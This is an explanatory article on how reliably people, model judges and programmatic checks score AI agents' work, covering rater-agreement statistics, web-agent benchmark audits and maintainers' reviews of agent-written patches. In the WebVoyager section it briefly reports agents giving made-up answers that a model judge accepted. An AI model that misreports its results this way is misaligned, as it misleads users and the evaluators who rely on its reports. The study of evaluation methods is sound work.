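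The intraclass correlation answers a slightly different question: how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the runs? Variance is the usual measure of variation, and it is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the runs differ in quality with a variance of 0.8. Strict and lenient raters add 0.3, and everything else, such as lapses of attention, adds 0.9. Then

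intraclass correlation = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.40

This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out the 0.3, which gives 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47. Consistency is enough for ranking agents if the same raters score all of them, but absolute agreement matters when a score has to meet a fixed threshold.

| What the raters gave | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
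| Unordered labels, three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scale, changing raters or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores that the evaluator will average | Intraclass correlation |
| Nearly all ratings the same | Raw agreement and the full table, with AC1 or AC2 beside kappa |

The intraclass correlation also depends on which runs the raters see. If the agent improves until nearly all its runs are good, the variance between runs might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the correlation would drop from 0.40 to 0.14 even if the raters were just as careful. Statistics based on variance are undefined when every score is the same. This happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where two annotators rating summaries of legal reasoning both gave the top score to every item on one question. The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on another question,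 where they counted items and the counts were well spread. Low reliability on a set of uniformly good runs is therefore weak evidence that the raters are poor.

### What more raters add

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. Rescale the scores so that the total variance of one rater's scores is 1. If one rater's reliability is *R*<sub>1</sub>, real differences between runs contribute *R*<sub>1</sub> of this variance and error contributes 1 − *R*<sub>1</sub>. Averaging *k* raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the error variance by *k*, provided the errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then

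*R*<sub>*k*</sub> = *R*<sub>1</sub> / (*R*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *R*<sub>1</sub>)/*k*) = *k* × *R*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*<sub>1</sub>)

If one rater's reliability is 0.40, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 for three raters and 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77 for five. Each additional rater adds less, so ten raters would reach 0.87, and it would take 14 to reach 0.90.

The formula also shows why panels of different sizes are hard to compare. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analyzes SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5. For coherence, a single expert's reliability was 0.56 and a single crowdworker's was 0.49. But the average of the five crowdworkers had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the three experts. The crowdworkers' average was more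 reliable only because there were more of them, and an average of three crowdworkers would have been less reliable than the experts' average.

Independence between raters is the assumption most likely to fail. The SummEval experts worked in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's earlier scores. SummEval reports that Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the increase may come from experts correcting mistakes, and some from experts deferring to their colleagues, which would raise agreement without adding information. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all raters share. If everyone overrates long answers, adding more raters makes the average more precise but leaves the bias in place.

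### A ceiling for automatic scores

Researchers often test an automatic metric, or a model judge, by correlating its scores with average human scores. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, but no metric can reach 1 because none can predict the raters' random errors.

Suppose a perfect metric gives every run exactly the score it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. The actual average is this score plus leftover error. Correlation is the covariance of two quantities (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are the square roots of their variances. The leftover error is unrelated to the perfect score, so the covariance is simply the variance of the perfect score. The formula reduces to

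highest possible correlation = √(variance of perfect scores / variance of average human scores) = √*R*<sub>*k*</sub>

With one rater whose reliability is 0.40, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the human scores is 0.63. It rises to 0.82 with three such raters and 0.88 with five. If a company checks a model judge against one manager with that reliability and gets a correlation of 0.55, the judge has reached 87% of the ceiling, which is much better than the raw correlation suggests. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a bound of the same form and points out that a metric close to it has little room for real improvement.

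The calculation is harder when some items have more raters than others, or provoke more disagreement. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes an estimate for such data. For each item, it divides the variance of the individual ratings by the number of ratings, which estimates the error remaining in that item's average score. Subtracting the mean of these errors from the variance of the average scores gives an estimate of the variance of the perfect scores. Dividing that estimate by the variance of the average scores and taking the square root gives the ceiling. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, so an evaluation with only two raters would be too small.

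If the estimate of the ceiling is right, its square should equal the correlation between two similar panels that rate the same items. This correlation is lower than the ceiling because both panels' ratings have errors, while a perfect metric has none. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split the raters of each of four existing datasets in half and compared the halves' ratings.

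| Dataset | Squared estimate from one half | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An intraclass correlation designed for equal numbers of raters did much worse on MovieLens, where films had between 5 and 583 ratings. It gave 0.90 when the halves correlated at only 0.73.

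Cumlin then applied the ceiling to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate speech recordings. On a set of 2,500 recordings, its correlation with human ratings was 0.87, and the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisier human ratings explain only part of this drop, because the program was also worse at predicting the ratings of these recordings.

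The test on divided datasets supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the ceiling would hold for a different kind of rater, because the raters in both halves came from the same pool and followed the same instructions. Anything those raters have in common, including a prejudice, counts as part of the perfect score.

### Strict and lenient raters

The intraclass correlation measures the effect of strict and lenient raters but doesn't correct for it. If a strict manager scores agent A and a lenient one scores agent B, B may score higher without being better. Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it.

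They work with odds. If a rater has a 75% chance of choosing "adequate" over "inadequate", the odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The many-facet Rasch model treats the natural logarithm of the odds as a sum of separate contributions:

log(odds of giving score *k* rather than *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>*k*</sub>

Here θ is the quality of the run, δ is how hard it is to get a high mark on the question, α is the rater's severity (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), and τ<sub>*k*</sub> is the extra difficulty of reaching that point on the scale. If θ is 2, δ is 0.5 and τ<sub>*k*</sub> is 0, then for a rater with a severity of 0.5 the sum is 1, the odds are 2.72 and the chance of the higher score is 73%. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the sum is 0 and the chance is 50%. In the model, the whole difference comes from the rater. The model can separate severity from quality only if raters' assignments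 overlap, because otherwise a strict rater and a batch of poor runs would produce the same low scores.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this model to compare language models with people. They took 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. In this study, θ is how hateful a comment is, so a severe rater is reluctant to call comments hateful.

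All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. After allowing for each model's general severity, they were too ready to answer yes to the overall question about hate speech, but generally too reluctant on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the extreme questions more literally. When they reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe, and the odds of giving the next higher score fell by a factor of up to 1.84. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, and all nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than the statistical model would otherwise predict.

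The estimates of τ<sub>*k*</sub> revealed a different kind of fault. Each point on a scale should be harder to reach than the one below it. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so an increase of one point didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so an evaluator who looked only at alpha would have kept the scale. People had trouble with the scale too, and the collection's creators had already reduced the five possible answers about genocide to two.

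Sachdeva and Boudol studied only hate speech, and each model rated each comment only once. The equation is not specific to hate speech, but applying it to agents would require questions that cover the whole range from bad runs to good ones, and far more ratings than most published evaluations collect.

### Error or real difference

All the methods so far treat disagreement as a nuisance. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces this view to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a way of estimating the true labels and each rater's error rate together. It contrasts this view with that of Barbara Plank, who argued in a 2022 paper that researchers should keep and use the variation in human labels. Someone who takes the first view will want more or better raters, whereas on Plank's view more raters would only measure the division of opinion more precisely.

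Both views can be right about different questions. A rater who misjudges whether the agent exchanged the correct lamp has made a mistake, but raters can reasonably disagree about whether it was appropriate to suggest a more expensive one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation error, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or differences between people. It cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. If that holds for agents, most disagreement about which of two replies is better would remain however well raters were trained.

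A single rater may also see more than one reasonable answer to a question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such questions indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms allow only one answer, which loses information. Suppose 100 people rate whether the suggestion about the expensive lamp was appropriate, and they split 50 to 50. Perhaps half firmly approve and half firmly object, or perhaps all 100 think either answer is defensible and each picked one at random. The form would record the same result in both cases.

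Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and call the marked answers a response set. In the first case, 50% of people would accept "appropriate", and in the second, 100% would. The researchers prove that response sets can't be worked out from forced choices unless the form tells raters what to do when they are torn between answers, for example, to choose a clearly defined "maybe".

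Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether this matters when choosing a model judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the final version of their paper, judges picked for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. People had supplied only forced choices for these tasks, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. When they assumed that this was rare, comparing the full distribution of forced choices worked nearly as well as using response sets. The 31% is therefore a possible loss in performance, and the usual loss is unknown. Collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items recovered most of the benefit, although marking several answers may be more tiring for raters.

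What an evaluator should report depends on whether disagreement between judges is treated as error or as a real difference of opinion. If it is error, the evaluator should report the final label or average score, the number of raters, the reliability of their average and the ceiling that reliability implies. If it is real, a majority verdict hides it, so the evaluator should report the split, as in "sixty per cent of customers found the suggestion appropriate", and say who the raters were. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) reports results separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't, and uses measures that keep the whole distribution of labels. For an agent, separate reporting would prevent a dispute about tone from obscuring a clear result about whether it filed the exchange.

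### Agreement on the wrong thing

Neither kind of report establishes validity, because raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Five raters who read only the closing message, for example, would probably all pass the run that overwrote the customer's address.

In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same summaries for the same four qualities, with the same instructions. Both panels were reliable, and one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But Narayanan found that the experts' average scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.01 to 0.07. The two panels were measuring different things under the same names, and there was too little rater error for correcting it to close the gap.

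The reason is unclear because the panels differed in more than expertise. The experts had a second round and the crowdworkers didn't. The data can't prove that the experts were right, but only their scores were useful for comparing the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores but about 1% in the crowd's, roughly what chance would produce. The choice of source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores. A developer choosing between the systems could have run this check before relying on either panel. The crowd's ratings failed it despite a reliability above 0.8, though passing it wouldn't have proved that they were valid.

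## Human verdicts compared with automatic scores

Researchers have tested automatic scores for agents by having people judge the same work, and found errors in both directions. Programmatic checks on web tasks often marked successful runs as failures, while the success rates that developers reported for agents on live websites were often too high.

Researchers were comparing automatic scores with human verdicts before language-model agents existed. In 2016, they compared text-overlap scores with people's ratings of replies from dialogue systems. The scores correlated only weakly with the ratings for casual Twitter conversations, and not at all for technical-support conversations about Ubuntu, an operating system. In one example, someone suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and the system's reply accepts. Both are reasonable, but the system's reply gets zero on BLEU, a text-overlap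 score, because its wording is different. Programmatic checks can also reject good work because it differs from the expected result.

### Successes that the checks missed

AgentRewardBench is a 2025 dataset of 1,302 web-agent trajectories from five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed them and judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself. By recording side effects, the experts would flag the agent that overwrote the lamp customer's address, which they might not do if they judged only success. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

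Taking the experts' verdicts as correct, the benchmarks' own checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that passed. Let *T* be the number of runs that both the check and the experts passed. The check passed *T*/0.838 runs in total and the experts passed *T*/0.559, so

reported success / expert-judged success = 0.559 / 0.838 = 0.67

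At these rates, an agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks would get a score of 20%. For 100 runs by such an agent, the verdicts would be:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check: pass | 16.8 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Check: fail | 13.2 | 66.8 | 80 |

The check and the experts agree on about 84 of the 100 runs, which isn't far below the experts' agreement with each other. But the check wrongly fails about four runs for every one it wrongly passes, so its errors don't cancel out.

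This error varied between agents, so it could change their ranking. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the success rates on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and several other websites. The last column shows the verdicts of a model judge.

| Model behind the agent | Experts (%) | Programmatic check (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
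| Claude 3.7 | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The experts scored Claude 22 percentage points above Qwen, but the automatic check scored it only one point above. The percentages are consistent with 78 runs for each agent. If that was the sample size, the experts counted 43 successes for Claude and 26 for Qwen, while the check counted 24 and 23. A developer who had only the check's scores would have had little reason to prefer Claude. Multiplying both scores by 1.5 to correct for the average error would still leave the two agents almost level.

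Twelve model judges were tested in the same way, and none did best on all five benchmarks. The most precise judge was GPT-4o working from a text version of each page. Of the runs it passed, 69.8% had succeeded, compared with 83.8% for the checks. It overestimated the success rates of all four agents on WebArena. Its success rates were slightly closer to the experts' on average (8.1 points away, against 9.8 for the checks). But because a pass from the checks was more likely to be correct, they would be the better choice for collecting successful runs to train a new agent on.

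### Audits of recorded failures

Dong and colleagues, whose reviewers had a kappa of 0.59, sampled 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to estimate how often such records are wrong. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled each run as a genuine failure, a success that the check had missed, a broken task or unclear. The two groups of human reviewers also labelled 104 of the runs. For those runs, the human labels took priority, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

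By this method, 15.3% of the failures were recorded wrongly (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The checks had missed a success in 10.7% of the recorded failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%.

| Benchmark | Setting | Failures audited | Missed successes | Broken tasks | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
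| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. On WebArena, the automatic check rejected an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a books forum. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for somewhere to eat met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block programs. Better answer matching would fix the first problem but not the second. One OSWorld task was also impossible, because the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

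An error rate of 15.3% is compatible with a recall of 55.9% because the two figures have different denominators. In the example of 100 runs, the check misses 13.2 of the 30 real successes (44%), but those 13.2 runs are only about 17% of the 80 recorded failures. The two results are not independent, because Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 trajectories from AgentRewardBench. The new evidence is mainly the 57 runs from OSWorld, where the checks missed eight successes (14%).

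The estimate depends on who audits the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude considered 7.7% of the recorded failures to be wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one human group each considered 13.5% wrong (14 runs), and the other human group considered 20.2% wrong (21 runs). The spread would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, with fewer disputed runs.

An auditor's verdicts also depend on what the auditor can see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the trajectories, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 then found 8 missed successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An auditor who has only a log of the agent's reasoning and actions is therefore likely to accept the automatic check's result too often.

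*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer agent, running GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. There were four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. People then reviewed every run that the automatic check had marked as a failure. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and they didn't accept the agent's own notes as proof. They found 47 missed successes among 468 recorded failures, or 10%, which is close to Dong and colleagues' 10.7%. The corrections raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, to between 35% and 38%.

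The corrections also removed a misleading result. Before the review, the agent without the written guidance passed 49 tasks with 15 steps but only 43 with 25, which suggested that the extra steps did harm. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, because the check had missed more successes in the longer runs.

Neither team reviewed recorded successes, and correcting only the failures can only raise a score. In the example of 100 runs, finding all 13.2 missed successes but none of the 3.2 wrong passes would give a success rate of 33.2%, when the true rate is 30%. Gan and colleagues' corrected rates are probably a little too high for the same reason.

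Reading failed trajectories can also show what went wrong. The most common fault in Dong and colleagues' sample, at 29.5% of the genuine failures, was repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show none. Gan and colleagues often found agents scrolling in loops, giving up on a search too soon or answering before they had the information. These diagnoses are less reliable than the verdicts. Dong and colleagues' two models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a recorded failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on its cause.

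### Why scores on live websites ran too high

WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as Amazon and Google Flights. Programmatic checks are hard to maintain because live pages change, so developers have relied on model judges, their own staff or both. By early 2025, several had reported success rates of 80% to 90%.

Xue and colleagues suspected that these figures were too optimistic and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They ran six agents on it. At least two people labelled each run from the task description, the actions and the screenshots, and a third resolved any conflict. Four of the agents succeeded on about 30% of the tasks. The best two were Claude Computer Use 3.7 with 56.3% and Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, with 61.3%. Three of the six can be compared with earlier WebVoyager results:

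| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager (%) | Human verdicts on Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89 | 30.0 |
| Operator | 87 | 61.3 |
| Agent-E | 73.2 | 28.0 |

The tasks also differed, so these differences don't measure judging error alone. To see how much easier WebVoyager was, Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that typed one query into Google and opened a result. People judged that it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A lenient model judge can't explain Agent-E's fall from 73% to 28%, because its WebVoyager score came from a human annotator, although the annotator may have been lenient. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google and stopped Agent-E and Browser Use after 25 steps, and both restrictions would have lowered the scores.

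Judging error made some difference. WebVoyager's model judge, which sees the screenshots and the agent's final answer, often accepted answers that the agent had made up. GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with people on only 73.9% of runs. The error ran in the opposite direction from WebArena's because a judge that reads the agent's own account of its work is more likely to accept a bad result, whereas a programmatic check typically errs by rejecting a good result that isn't on its list.

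Developers' procedures pushed the scores up further. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) compared the methods behind 11 published WebVoyager scores. Browser Use's developers made the one-sided correction described above, having people review the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failed or unknown but not those it had passed. They also dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. The company Skyvern made some tasks easier, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars when the original required five.

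Some WebVoyager tasks are so vague that careful people can reach different verdicts. In one, the agent must search for the latest preprints (early versions of research papers) about quantum computing. Some raters would pass an agent that ran the search, while others would expect it to name a paper. Another task uses the word "book" when the agent only has to find a hotel. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks, each with a specified website and written criteria for success. Two researchers reviewed every run and agreed on 95.9% of them. Operator's success rate was 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported.

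That comparison is also confounded, because Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any agent that found the answer on the wrong website. Most of them also work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E. But the high agreement is useful evidence that much of the disagreement about success comes from how the task is worded, and that evaluators can remove that disagreement before rating begins.

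### A judge designed to match human verdicts

Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, a model judge meant to avoid these faults. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key points in the task description, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
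3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

The second step exists because a long run can have more than 100 screenshots, too many for a model to process at once, and the last screenshot alone may not show whether the agent set the right filters. WebJudge isn't given the agent's final answer, so invented claims in that answer can't affect its verdict, but it also can't detect when an agent opens the right page and reports the wrong price.

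With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average, and the success rates it reported differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. For Operator, WebJudge reported a success rate of 58.3% and people reported 61.3%. These rates are close mainly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. WebJudge and people disagreed on 16.3% of the 300 runs. Together with the 3-point gap, this implies that WebJudge wrongly failed about 29 runs (9.7%) and wrongly passed about 20 (6.7%). The kappa for these verdicts works out at 0.66.

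The errors don't always cancel. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people only slightly less often on Operator's runs (81.8%), but it put Operator's success rate at 71.8%. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge's scores will be too high or too low.

WebJudge's instructions also set debatable criteria for success. Under its instructions, WebJudge should fail a run if the user wants something for less than $50 and the agent filters for less than $25. It should also generally fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box instead of using the website's filters, because the search can't guarantee that every result meets them. A shopper who got a suitable product might not care how the agent found it. These rules partly grade how the agent searched, and another team could reasonably leave them out.

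The success rates from 2025 are now out of date. In March 2026, Browser Use reported that its current agent succeeded on 97% of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. The three closest competitors in its comparison scored 86%, 81% and 78%, and Operator scored 61%. Browser Use had scored 30% a year earlier. Most of its increase must be real, because it is far larger than any gap Xue and colleagues found between WebJudge and people.

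The exact figure is less certain because the company scored the runs with its own model judge, which it describes as aligned with human judges. At 97%, an agent has failed only nine of 300 tasks, so a few tasks wrongly marked as passed would affect the score as much as a real difference between the leading agents. Steel warns in its public results table, *Online-Mind2Web*, that scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a custom judge decided. Operator's 61% also matches the human verdicts from 2025, so the comparison may well combine scores from different kinds of judge. OSU NLP, the research group behind the benchmark, charts human-judged success rates on its leaderboard and asks developers who score automatically to use o4-mini.

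### The case for programmatic checks

Programmatic checks did very well on WorkArena, where agents carry out office tasks in ServiceNow's software. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among its 24 recorded failures. In AgentRewardBench, the experts agreed with every pass that WorkArena's checks gave. The tasks have definite results, such as a record with specific field values, and the checks inspect those fields directly.

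The evidence is limited, because zero errors in 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The result also doesn't carry over to WorkArena++, a more complex successor. On that benchmark, the four agents in AgentRewardBench had success rates of 3.5% to 11.5% by the checks and 9.2% to 18.4% by the experts' judgements. Qwen ranked first by the checks but third by the experts' judgements.

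Checks are also cheap to run and free of the random variation in a model's answers, according to *TimeWarp* (2026), which describes another web benchmark. That benchmark uses checks for 229 of its 231 goals and falls back on a model judge for subjective tasks. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same trajectories, its success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. That variation is small, but it could hide a minor improvement in an agent. The two human groups in Dong and colleagues' audit differed by much more.

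Researchers can also repair a faulty check once human review exposes the fault. In 2025, *WebArena Verified* reported an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The researchers clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checks that didn't fit their tasks, and looked at the website's underlying data when a task was supposed to change something. On the one agent they tested, the new version missed about 11% fewer successes.

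ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains the scoring with a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May. An agent might write some months as "Jan" and "Feb" and others as "March" and "April". The old method, which looked for an exact piece of text, could easily fail this answer. The new check treats the values as months, converts them to the same form and compares them with the reference.

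The repairs also address wrong passes, which the audits of failures couldn't detect. If a task asked for some data and the agent only opened the right page, the original check could pass it. The new version would fail this run because it requires the agent to declare whether it retrieved data, changed data or merely navigated to a page. *Environment Maps* (2026) supports the change. It found that checks in the original style had wrongly passed some runs that contained formatting errors or invented information. The researchers could catch these errors only by inspecting the full record of traffic between the browser and the website.

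WebArena Verified scores a run from that traffic record and the agent's answer, so the website doesn't need to be running during scoring. If someone later finds another mistake in a check, the evaluator can correct it and re-score old runs. Each result also includes a code that identifies the version of the tasks and the scoring program, which is useful because the benchmark keeps changing. For example, the paper describes a "hard" selection of 137 tasks, while the current documentation has 258.

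Even a repaired check can fail an agent that completes a task in a way the check's author didn't expect. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares an agent that clicks through web pages with one that can send instructions directly to a website's programming interface. For some tasks, WebArena Verified checks for a particular browser request, which the second agent never makes even when it completes the task. The researchers had to build their own scoring system to compare the two fairly, and their main evaluation used 581 of the tasks.

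Other teams have changed WebArena in different ways. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out 23 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia those tasks need. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses its own combination of checks on the final page and its address, plus a majority vote among five model judges. Success rates reported for WebArena are therefore comparable only if the tasks and the scoring method were the same.

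## Professionals grading finished work

Programmatic checks on web tasks often reject good work. In software, the opposite error matters more, because an agent's code can pass every test and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. Some researchers have therefore asked people from the relevant occupation whether a finished product is good enough to use, which is the most practical form of adequacy. The reported success rates range from zero to about 70%, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

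### Code that passes its tests

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes by submitting a patch, a set of edits. A maintainer decides whether to merge the patch into the official version. Most coding benchmarks replace the maintainer with tests that run the patched program and check its behaviour.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares whether an agent's code passes tests with whether it is fit to merge. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

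| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the tests were a poor guide to the rest of the work. But only four passing patches were reviewed, and although none was accepted, that is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 60%. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

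A second study, by METR (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written it.

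The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

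The 68% is uncertain, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted score of the model in the example between 43% and 63%. The gap would probably remain, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose a main reason:

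- The patch didn't solve the problem, or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests might have caught the first two failures, while the third depends more on the maintainer's judgement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, an improvement that the final acceptance rates alone would not show. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains were mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

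The tests seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. METR also checked a non-random sample of 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where this had happened. The benchmark's creators had already screened out tests that were too strict, which may explain the contrast with WebArena.

The choice of standard greatly affects forecasts. METR often summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths. Evidence that the gap was growing was weak, and it mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

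All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the shares shouldn't be applied to current agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also recommends abandoning the benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning that models have been trained on its problems.

### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards once, because having them review every patch from every new model would be slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which had 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and their marking criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task.

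Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. For example, a patch that passes every blocker and meets criteria worth 80% of the total weight scores 80%, but it would score zero if it also edited a file that the maintainer had put off limits.

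The criteria use ordinary tests to check whether the patch works, and commands to check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. The agent's own tests must fail when run on the original code, since a test that passes before the repair can't detect the bug. Limits on the size and location of the edits catch unnecessary changes. One language model reviews the code for style and design, and another adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names from the ones the maintainer expected.

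In one task, the maintainer's criteria covered a problem that an ordinary test would miss. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was identical, but the maintainer had made splitting warnings this way a blocker, because if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. That objection is sensible, though a different maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned the problem in a comment.

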